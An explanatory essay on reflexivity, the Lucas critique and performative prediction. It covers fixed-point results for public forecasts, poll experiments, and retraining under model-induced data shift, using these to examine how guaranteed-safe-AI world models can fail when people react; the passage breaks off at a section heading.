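# Reflexivity and the Lucas critique: why models of people fail when people react to them

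## What a safety guarantee asks of a model of people

In the social sciences, reflexivity is the effect that beliefs about a social system have on that system. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If a traffic service predicts a jam on the motorway, so many drivers may take another road that the jam never forms. Predicting an eclipse, by contrast, does not affect when it happens. In economics, the problem takes a second form when governments act on models. The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, is the argument that relationships estimated under one government policy can break down under another because people adjust to the change.

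Anyone who plans to act on a model of people faces this difficulty, and a recent proposal in AI safety shows it clearly. Under the proposal, an AI system may act only when a mathematical proof, or a calculated bound on the risk, shows that its behaviour is acceptable. The proof relies on a model of the world, which has to cover what people do wherever the AI's actions affect them. The proof is useful only if this model stays accurate while the AI acts on it.

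### What a formal model of a social system contains

A formal model of a social system includes a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. It also includes the *actions* available to whoever is trying to influence the system, and a *transition rule* that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) for every combination of state and action. The rule contains *parameters*, which are fixed numbers such as the speed at which people forget a disaster.

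Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a model of this kind for an imaginary town on a river. Its state consists of the size of the town, its distance from the river, the height of its levees (the embankments that hold the water back) and the residents' awareness of flood risk. In the years between floods, awareness M follows the equation

dM/dt = −μM

where μ is the rate of forgetting. If μ were 0.05 per year, to take an invented value, half the awareness would be gone after about fourteen years. A flood pushes awareness back up in proportion to the damage, but usually by less if the town raises its levees afterwards, because the extra height makes people feel safe. High awareness drives the town away from the river, and as awareness fades the town drifts back for the sake of trade.

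The model also contains a rule that the town raises the levees after a flood if the damage exceeded the cost of the work and the town can still afford it. A rule like this is a *policy*, which specifies which action to take in which situation. A single action, such as adding a metre to the levee in one particular spring, is not a policy.

Estimating such a model from past behaviour means searching for the parameter values that make it most closely reproduce what people did. Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019) did this for the German city of Dresden in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, using flood records that go back to 1798. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows it by ruling out values that fit the data poorly. The resulting ranges were narrow even though the data were rough, and the team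 could estimate what they called the society's "forgetfulness".

That number describes how people in Dresden behaved under the defences they had. Barendrecht and colleagues divide the history of the city's flood protection into four periods, one of which runs from 1831 to 2010, and treat the level of protection as an external input to the model. In their equations, only flood losses raise awareness, so the model's residents become careless after a long period without floods, which seems realistic. But the equations can't represent a resident who buys a plot by the river as soon as they hear that much better defences are coming.

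### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with a common structure. Their complaint about current practice is that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, and they build it from these components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
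- The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution to allow for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The specification ψ takes the AI's policy π and the world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For an AI in charge of flood defences, ψ might be the probability that no flood destroys more than a hundred homes in the next fifty years, and the permissible range might be anything above 0.999.

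A proof that ψ(π, m) exceeds 0.999 is a theorem about the model m. Applying it to the real river and town requires an estimate of how far m can be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. The formula also requires ε to be the chance of error while the AI is acting. If engineers measure ε before switching the AI on, their estimate applies to a world without the AI.

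The definition of guaranteed safe AI addresses this, at least as a requirement. All potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification "should be modelled (and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated)". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) defines an over-approximate model as one that may include more behaviours than can really occur. If the AI is safe under all of them, it is safe under the ones that do occur. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. The world model would list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against every one.

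If the set of possible behaviors is too broad, everything looks dangerous. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a self-driving car in city traffic, over-approximation would probably produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Similarly, if a flood model allows residents to do anything, including camp in the riverbed, no way of running the gates will pass. Someone has to narrow the set, and the obvious guide is what people have done in the past.

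The formal definition can also miss reactions because its world model takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the AI's policy. People may respond to the policy as a whole, for instance because they have come to expect that the gates will always close in time. The model can represent this response only if its builders include those expectations in the state, which the formalism permits.

An AI that acts on a verified model of a whole town is still a hypothetical case, although a useful one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and calls them challenging to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on the subject, and its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the first applications would be in cybersecurity. In fields such as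 epidemiology and macroeconomic modelling, she expects that verifiers may have to check models for consistency rather than correctness. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise concede that social phenomena cannot be treated as rigorously as a sensor can.

### An AI that runs the flood defences

An AI might run the flood defences of such a town, on a wide plain beside a river. It operates the gates and pumps and decides where to strengthen the levees. Its world model combines the physics of the river with an estimate of how quickly people build on the plain. Engineers based that estimate on decades when human crews ran the defences and water got into the streets every few winters. The verifier has proved that, under the AI's policy, flood losses will stay below an agreed limit.

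The AI then does its job better than the crews did, and the small floods stop. After one dry winter follows another, residents who used to build uphill come to trust the defences and build houses on the plain. Eventually a flood too large for any gate or levee reaches far more houses than the world model included. How far the losses exceed the limit depends on how quickly residents' growing trust leads them to build there.

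A *regime* is the policy in force over a period, as the people subject to it understand it. Here the regime has changed, because residents used to expect water in the streets every few winters and now expect the AI to keep the plain dry.

Flood researchers call this pattern the levee effect, and Di Baldassarre and colleagues trace it to work from 1945. Their model reproduces it, with fewer floods overall and rare catastrophic ones, but the model describes an imaginary town and can only show that the mechanism is internally consistent. Better evidence comes from the United States. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* combined records of thousands of levee systems with about seventy years of land-use data, and found that after levee construction, building sped up more on the protected land than in the surrounding area. This is an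 association, and towns may well build levees where they already expect growth. The comparison with the surrounding area only partly rules this out.

In the story so far, nobody in the town has read the world model. The residents build houses because the streets are dry, and they would do so even if the model were kept secret. They are responding to a policy that someone acted on. People can also respond to a published forecast that they have read.

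A large experiment in the same setting shows the effect of the publication channel. In *Expecting Climate Change*, Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024) studied a trial in which the American property website Redfin randomly chose which of 17.5 million users would see a flood-risk score for each home. Redfin reports that users who had been viewing homes with an average score of 8.5, in the severe-to-extreme range, went on to bid on homes with an average of 3.9 once they could see the scores. Some of these users might have moved to safer homes anyway, so the randomised comparison is firmer evidence that the scores changed what people did than this comparison with their earlier browsing. Fairweather and colleagues also found that the information changed property prices. Publishing the scores did not change the flood risk, so the scores can remain accurate, but publication can make a forecast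 of who will live in the risky houses, or what those houses will sell for, wrong.

Secrecy would close the publication channel but leave the other one open. Guaranteed safe AI also largely rules out secrecy, since Dalrymple and colleagues list public scrutiny as a main benefit of their approach: regulators and the public can inspect the specification and challenge the assumptions behind it. But a certificate stating that the plain will almost certainly stay below its loss limit is itself a forecast, and a family choosing a plot of land can read it.

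### A model that is right until someone uses it

Models that fail because people react to them differ from models that fail in the usual ways, which don't depend on whether anyone uses the model. An engineer who misjudges how much water a channel can carry has a false model before anyone acts on it, and better measurements will fix it. Random noise does not make a model false. If the yearly chance of a flood is one in a hundred, two floods in a row are bad luck. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow so fast that long-range predictions become worthless even though the equations are exact.

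People's reactions can make a model false even if it was exactly right before. In discussing the limits of testing, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car might complete a million safe miles, but that this result might stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wary drivers cut in front of the car in 1% of encounters, and drivers who have learned that it always brakes do so in 5%. During testing, nine drivers in ten are wary, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, and a model that predicts 1.4% is accurate. After some years, only one driver in ten is still wary, and the rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. Drivers in each group behave as they did before, but the mix of the two groups has changed. A larger sample from the test period would only have estimated the 1.4% more precisely.

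This could be called ordinary model error, since a complete model would in principle have included the drivers' beliefs. People who work on robots already ask for such models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a robot's world model has to represent what people intend, because their counteractions shift with the path the robot takes. But the modeler would have to know the 5%, and how fast wariness wears off, before there are many such cars on the road. Good predictions on old data do not supply that information, which is one reason to agree with *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe.

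A better proof does not help either, because nobody can write down the rules by which residents decide to trust a levee. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes models written as programs that reproduce an environment's declared rules exactly, so that any remaining error lies in the specification or in perception. That is a real gain where a designer can write down the rules.

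Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a related worry, that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model well enough. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself be a sign that good models are possible, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions that could be false. The first answer helps with people's reactions only if the stated uncertainty is wide enough to include them. The second shows at most that someone could predict how people will react, not that the model in the proof does.

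### Forecasts that stay true after people react

A forecast can sometimes remain correct after people react to it. Suppose the town publishes a forecast of x new houses on the plain next year, and builders who have seen it put up f(x) houses. The *response function* f gives what people do for each forecast published or, in other cases, for each policy adopted. A forecast that remains correct is a *fixed point* of f, which is a value that the function returns unchanged. If the town forecasts 300 houses and the builders then put up 300, 300 is a fixed point.

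An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody has reason to act differently, given what the others do and expect. The plain might stay empty, for example, because no shop will open there without customers and no family will move there without shops. This can happen without any published forecast, so "equilibrium" and "fixed point" are not interchangeable, though economists often find an equilibrium by looking for a fixed point.

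*Rational expectations* is the assumption that people's forecasts match the probabilities implied by the model itself. If the chance of a flood on the plain is 1% a year in the model, residents also use 1% when they decide whether to buy a house there. The forgetful residents in the model of Di Baldassarre and colleagues lack rational expectations, since their awareness fades while the river stays just as dangerous. But the problem with the AI's flood defences would arise even if nobody were forgetful or mistaken, because residents with rational expectations would also build more on a plain that the AI had made safer. A world model estimated under the old crews would fail to predict those houses too.

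## Whether a public forecast of human behaviour can come true

If a town forecasts 300 new houses and builders then put up 300, the forecast is a fixed point of the builders' response function. A town may not always be able to find such a number, because builders might respond to every possible forecast by building a number of houses other than the one forecast.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces this worry to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can be *self-defeating*, meaning that publishing it makes it fail. Suppose a ministry forecasts a high price for wheat. Farmers who believe the forecast sow more, and the extra grain brings the price down. If the ministry foresees this and publishes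 a lower price, farmers sow less and the price ends up above the forecast. Each time the ministry adjusts its forecast, the farmers can adjust how much they sow. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from his enemy Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on.

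According to the blog post *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), Morgenstern also thought that economic data were too mixed, and the samples too small, for statistical induction. These objections apply equally to unpublished forecasts, so solving the problem of endless adjustment would not answer them.

A forecast can also be *self-fulfilling*, meaning that it comes true because someone made it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their money and the bank collapses. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy more narrowly, as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all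 along.

Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few other ways to earn a living. Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. He discussed self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, calling them "suicidal" prophecies.

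### Why a correct forecast can exist

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) gave one of the first answers to Morgenstern's puzzle, for the market in a single commodity. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about elections the same year. Let P be the published forecast and p the outcome. Because people react to the forecast, p = R(P), where R is the response function. The public forecast is correct when R(P) = P.

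They used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that such a value exists. When there is only one number to forecast, a drawing shows why it works. The forecast runs from 0% to 100% along the bottom of a square, and the outcome runs from 0% to 100% up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge the forecast is 0%, and the outcome can't be lower than that, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100%, and the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

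Let g(P) = R(P) − P. Then g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0, so if g is continuous, it must equal zero at some P from 0 to 1.

The argument requires R to be continuous, so that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. It also requires R to be bounded, so that outcomes stay within the range of possible forecasts. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

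Suppose, with invented numbers, that some voters like to back a winner, and that a candidate's share of the vote is

R(P) = 0.3 + 0.4P

In this example, a candidate's share of the vote is 0.3 + 0.4P, where P is the share voters expect her to get. Before anyone publishes a forecast, voters expect her to get 40%, so 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 46% of them intend to vote for her. If a pollster publishes this figure, it will be wrong, because voters will then expect 46% and the candidate will get 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 48.4%. A published forecast of 50% would be correct, because P = 0.5 solves P = 0.3 + 0.4P.

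This forecast is correct, but publishing it raises the candidate's share of the vote by four percentage points, which turns a defeat into a tie in a two-way race.

The pollster could also approach 50% by trial and error, since publishing 48.4% would produce 49.4%, and so on. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a correct forecast is possible if these successive corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. A fixed point, and therefore a correct forecast, can exist even when the corrections never converge. Suppose drivers choose between a coast road and an inland road, and avoid whichever is forecast to be busy, so that if the forecast share on the coast road is P, the actual share is R(P) = 1 − P. If the traffic service forecasts 40%, then 60% of drivers take the coast road. If it corrects the forecast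 to 60%, then 40% take it, and further corrections alternate between the two figures for ever. But a service that knows R can solve P = 1 − P and publish the correct forecast, 50%, at the first attempt.

### When reactions jump

Some response functions have no fixed point. Suppose that 90% of a village will come to an event if the forecast attendance is below 60%, but only 30% will come otherwise, because many villagers dislike crowds. A forecast below 60% is wrong because 90% come, and a forecast of 60% or more is wrong because 30% come. In the drawing, the curve is above the diagonal until the forecast reaches 60% and then jumps below it, so the two never meet.

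The example depends on everyone who dislikes crowds having the same cut-off. If their cut-offs are instead spread evenly between 50% and 70%, attendance falls gradually from 90% to 30% over that range, and a forecast of 60% is correct. But if the organisers publish 58%, just two points lower, 66% of the village will turn up and the forecast will be wrong by eight points.

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon's use of continuous variables was illegitimate. An electorate consists of whole people, so a vote share can only change in steps. Simon replied that year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The cosmologist John Barrow raised the objection again a year later in a letter to a newspaper, *In short* (1998), writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

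The critics are right that an exactly correct forecast may not exist, even in a large electorate. But if raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be correct to within a single vote, which is accurate enough for polling. The objection matters more when many people switch at once, as in the village, or when the forecast is about one person's choice. Holmes can get off only at Dover or at the earlier station, so the only intermediate forecast is a probability.

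*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) raises a different objection, that the main difficulty in Simon's proof is sociological rather than mathematical. This seems fair, because the theorem shows what follows if voters respond smoothly to forecasts, but showing that they do requires evidence about voters.

Even if people react abruptly to small changes in a forecast, forecasts can match outcomes on average when the forecaster chooses at random which number to publish. Perdomo proves this for bounded outcomes and gives algorithms that find such forecasts. The organisers of the village event could publish 59% on about half of the evenings and 60% on the others. Attendance would be 90% after a forecast of 59% and 30% after a forecast of 60%, which averages about 60%. But each forecast would miss by about thirty points, so it would not help the organisers decide how many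 chairs to put out. Perdomo stresses that forecasts can meet a strict version of his standard and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### What the forecaster has to know

Even if a correct forecast exists, someone has to calculate it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast.

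In the election example, 50% is the correct forecast only if all voters believe it. If half of them ignore the pollster and go on assuming 40%, the response function becomes

R(P) = 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.5 × P + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.38 + 0.2P

and the correct forecast is 47.5%. A pollster who publishes 50% in the belief that everyone is listening will see the candidate get 48%. That mistake may cost the pollster some trust, which changes R again before the next election. And since a country holds a general election only every few years, the pollster has few chances to measure R in the first place.

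Palacio-Vera also reports a 1964 result by the economist K. W. Rothschild about farm prices. If the public forecast is exactly right and the market is stable to begin with, the price swings less and less until it settles. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more hopeful about some groups. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. After each round, people compare what they expected with what happened and correct part of the error:

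Zₜ₊₁ = Zₜ + α(Yₜ − Zₜ)

Here Z is the share of people they expected to act in a certain way, Y is the share who did, and α is the fraction of the error they correct.

Suppose the drivers first expect 40% of traffic to take the coast road, and correct four-fifths of their error each week (α = 0.8). The share taking the coast road is 60% in the first week, then 44%, 54% and 48%, and it settles at 50%. A forecast that it will settle at 50% comes true whether or not the drivers believe it, so the traffic service does not need to know how much they trust it. If they corrected the whole error each week (α = 1), the share would swing between 60% and 40% for ever. Palacio-Vera finds that groups that mix hermits and trackers also settle.

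But drivers choose again every week, whereas voters choose only once and can't correct their expectations if the pollster has misjudged their reaction. Palacio-Vera adds that the equilibrium must not move before people reach it. He also assumes there are no threshold effects like the one in the village.

If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, almost any public forecast comes true. It can be correct even if nobody could have privately predicted what the group would do without it. With partial belief, the reverse can happen. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the true figure will be half the announced one. The public forecast is false, but the private forecast of seven-sixteenths is correct. More than one public forecast could have come true for Merton's bank, since depositors who believed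 it would survive would have left their money there.

### Forecasts for a whole economy

Grunberg and Modigliani's example had one market and one price. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, asked whether their result holds in a general equilibrium model, where people trade many goods at once and face uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

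One reason more data can make a forecast less accurate is that people may infer from the forecast what the forecaster knows. Suppose the ministry knows whether the coming season will be wet or dry, and farmers do not. If farmers learn nothing, they all sow the same amount, and wheat costs 6 after a dry season and 4 after a wet one. If the ministry forecasts 6 for a dry season and 4 for a wet one, farmers can infer the weather from the forecast, and they adjust their sowing so that the price is 5 either way. If it forecasts 5 in both cases, farmers learn nothing and the price is 6 or 4 again. No forecast that uses the ministry's weather data is correct. A ministry that ignored the data could forecast an average price of 5, and over the years it would be right.

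The example depends on the coincidence that the farmers' adjustment exactly cancels the effect of the weather. If the adjustment left the price at 5.1 in the dry season and 4.9 in the wet season, the ministry could forecast both prices correctly. Jordan's finding likewise shows what can happen, not how often it happens in real economies. Still, it means that extending the 1954 result from one market to a whole economy requires further argument.

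### Whether published polls move opinion

How much this matters to pollsters depends on the slope of R. If voters ignore polls, the slope is zero and the private forecast is also the correct public one. Polls might attract voters to the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked to others about how they would vote.

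David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, ran an experiment that we can use to estimate the slope. In late 2011 and early 2012, they asked 234 Americans in an online survey how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to vote for each of three policies in a national referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and paying for election campaigns with public money. After some unrelated questions, each person saw a figure for public support for each policy, described as an average of the best available polls. The researchers had actually drawn each figure at random from values between 20% and 80%. They then asked the voting questions again.

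People who saw 80% were about 8 points more supportive than people who saw 20%, after allowing for their earlier answers. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign finance, and only the free trade result was statistically significant on its own. People with strong initial views moved least. Free trade divided the parties less than the other two issues did, and more people began near the middle of the scale on that issue.

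Eight points over a range of sixty is a slope of about 0.135, a third of the 0.4 in the election example. In that example, voters had assumed the candidate would get 40%, and 46% of them intended to vote for her. If they responded this weakly to a forecast, the correct public forecast would be 46.9%, and a pollster who published 46% would be wrong by less than a point. Even with the steeper slope for free trade, about 0.225, the correct forecast would be 47.7%.

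Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can set off cascades, in which a majority grows because polls report that it is growing. Their average estimate gives little support for this. By that estimate, one extra point in a poll adds 0.135 points of support. If each later poll reports the previous gain, the second gain is only 0.018 points, and all the gains together come to about 0.16 points. A cascade would need each extra point in a poll to add nearly one point of support. The experiment may understate the effect, since people saw only one figure per policy, whereas voters in real campaigns see many polls over several months. It may also overstate the effect, because the researchers asked for people's views immediately after showing them the figure and did not check whether the change lasted.

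## Performative prediction, or learning from data that the model changes

A bank that uses machine learning gives each loan applicant a score and periodically refits its model to the latest repayment records. Those records depend on the earlier scores, because the bank charges applicants rated as risky a higher interest rate, which makes their loans harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a mathematical theory of such cases and analyzes where repeated refitting leads.

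Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, and training searches for the θ with the lowest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. It is like the response function in the election example, but it returns a distribution of people and outcomes instead of a single number.

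The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the error of model θ on one case z, for example as the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A bank with a stable model can stop retraining, because refitting to the new records returns the same θ. But the bank can't tell from those records how a different model would have done, since that model would have produced different records.

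### A coin that reacts to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between the two with a biased coin. Each coin has a mark X on it, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the difference that the mark makes anyway and ε is the strength of the reaction to the forecast.

In a lending example with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, heads represents a loan default and X = +1 a poor credit history. If the bank starts by giving everyone the same score (θ = 0), 60% of borrowers with poor histories default and 40% of the others do. A model fitted to these records has θ = 0.1. Once the bank uses it, borrowers with poor histories pay more interest and 62.5% of them default, while the others pay less and 37.5% default. Repeated refitting gives θ = 0.125, then 0.131, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.133. At that point,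 the predicted default rate for borrowers with poor histories matches the actual rate of 63.3%.

This model is stable, but it does not have the lowest error. The expected squared error works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is 0.2322 for the stable model. The minimum is 0.2300, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

The optimal model predicts that 70% of borrowers with poor histories will default, but only 65% do. Its forecast for the other group is also off by five points. Its error is still lower than the stable model's because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' default rates further apart, to 65% and 35%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. "Optimal" means only that the bank's error is as low as possible, and borrowers with poor histories default more often under the optimal model than under the stable one.

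### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's reactions are weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their condition uses these quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as a heap of earth and asks how far, on average, someone would have to carry the earth to turn one heap into the other.
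- *Strong convexity* γ means that the loss, plotted against θ, curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. The curve then has a single lowest point, and small disturbances cannot move that point far.
- *Smoothness* β means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β when either the model or the data move by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model and retraining reaches it from any starting point.

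To see why, suppose the bank changes its deployed model by d. The data then move by at most εd. At the old best fit, the average slope of the loss was zero, and on the new data it is at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of θ, the new best fit is at most βεd/γ away from the old one. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies any gap between two models by at most εβ/γ. When that factor is below one, the sequence of models converges to a single point.

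For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges for any ε below 1. With ε = 0.25, each round divides the distance to the stable model by four, from 0.033 to 0.008 to 0.002.

The condition also applies to a single public forecast with squared error, where ε is the steepness of the response function. In the poll experiment the steepness was about 0.135, so a pollster who kept correcting the forecast would be close to the right number after a round or two. For the drivers choosing between the coast road and the inland road, the steepness is exactly 1. That falls just outside the condition, which is why corrections to their forecast never settle.

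None of the three assumptions can be dropped. Suppose the loss is the outcome multiplied by θ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is εθ. For any given outcome, this loss has no curvature in θ. The best fit is −1 after a positive outcome and 1 after a negative one, so retraining flips between the two however weakly people react. Jumps in the outcome can cause the same problem. In the village where no forecast of attendance was correct, retraining would alternate between forecasts of 90% and 30%.

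Perdomo and colleagues also used data on about 18,000 real borrowers to simulate a bank whose applicants could change three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only slightly, and failed to settle when they changed them a lot. It also settled in some cases where the theorem gives no guarantee, so the theorem's condition may be stricter than a particular bank needs. The researchers chose the equation for how applicants reacted, so the simulation tests the theory but provides little evidence about real applicants.

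### A stable model can be the worst one

In the coin example, the stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit can be too loose to be useful, and that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

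In a version of their example with simple numbers, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z is always 0.75θ, and the loss is

ℓ = −θz + ½θ²

Here β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the retraining theorem applies. If the first model has θ = 1, the next has 0.75, the next 0.56, and the sequence converges to 0. Each retrained model is the best fit to the latest data, but its performative risk, −0.25θ², is higher than the previous model's. The risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 and then −0.08, and reaches its maximum of 0 at the stable model.

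The same loss can be written as ½(z − θ)² − ½z². The first term penalises wrong forecasts, and the second rewards large outcomes. Retraining treats the data as fixed, so it minimises only the first term. It ends at a model that forecasts perfectly but gets no reward from the second term.

The example is artificial and assumes a modeller who cares about the outcome as well as accuracy. Most institutions do care about both, though. For example, a school that forecasts which pupils will drop out would rather its forecast be wrong than have a pupil drop out.

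Miller and colleagues also found that the performative risk is itself convex if ε is at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining, and the distribution map meets a further technical condition. A modeller can then reach the optimum by gradient descent on the performative risk. Retraining still moves towards the stable model, which need not be the optimum. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map first, then choosing the model that does best according to the estimate. This requires the modeller to deploy models that differ enough to reveal how people react, including some that the modeller expects to perform poorly.

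### Calibrated forecasts without smooth reactions

Almost all of this theory assumes that small changes in a model have small effects. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on how well such models generalise from samples, still assumes continuous effects. But many institutions act on cut-offs. If a school gives extra help to every pupil who scores below a cut-off, a pupil's chance of graduating may jump at that score, and no finite ε bounds the reaction.

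Perdomo's 2025 theorem does without smoothness by asking for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the occasions when the forecast was 70%, the event happened about 70% of the time. The stricter version also requires this within groups, such as rural pupils or pupils with many absences. Formally, for every test c in some chosen collection, the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

must be close to zero, where x describes the person, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. If c is always 1, the forecasts only have to be right on average. Richer collections of tests can catch a forecaster who is too high for some people and too low for others.

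One algorithm that achieves this uses its past errors to choose each new forecast. For each possible value of p, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. If the sum shows that past forecasts near p were too low, it tries a higher value, until it finds a p at which the sum is zero. Whatever people then do, the new error does not reinforce the old ones, so the total error grows only like the square root of the number of forecasts, and the average error shrinks towards zero. The final forecaster randomly picks one of the rules that the algorithm used along the way.

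The algorithm needs many repetitions but no information about how people react, whereas the forecaster in the 1954 existence proof had to know the whole response function. A school system that scores thousands of pupils a year can provide enough repetitions, but general elections are too rare.

The village event shows how weak the guarantee is. If the organisers toss a fair coin to choose between a forecast just below 60% and one just above it, their forecasts will pass the tests, although every one is off by about thirty points. The tests are continuous in p, so they treat 59.9% and 60.1% almost alike, and the two errors cancel. A test that could separate forecasts below 60% from those above would detect the errors.

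In Perdomo's example, an event either happens or doesn't. If the forecast is 50% or less, the event is one percentage point more likely than forecast, and if the forecast is higher, it is one point less likely. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly above 50% is calibrated. But the two forecasts differ so little that they explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their expected squared error is 0.25. A forecaster who always published 0% would be slightly wrong, since the event would then happen 1% of the time, but would have an expected squared error of only 0.01. Always publishing 100% would give the same error.

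The example uses squared error, so the worst case in Miller and colleagues' paper does not depend on a loss that rewards certain outcomes. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, calibrated forecasts of this kind are performatively stable. Online calibration therefore produces stable forecasts, as retraining does, even when reactions jump, and it has the same drawback.

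### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

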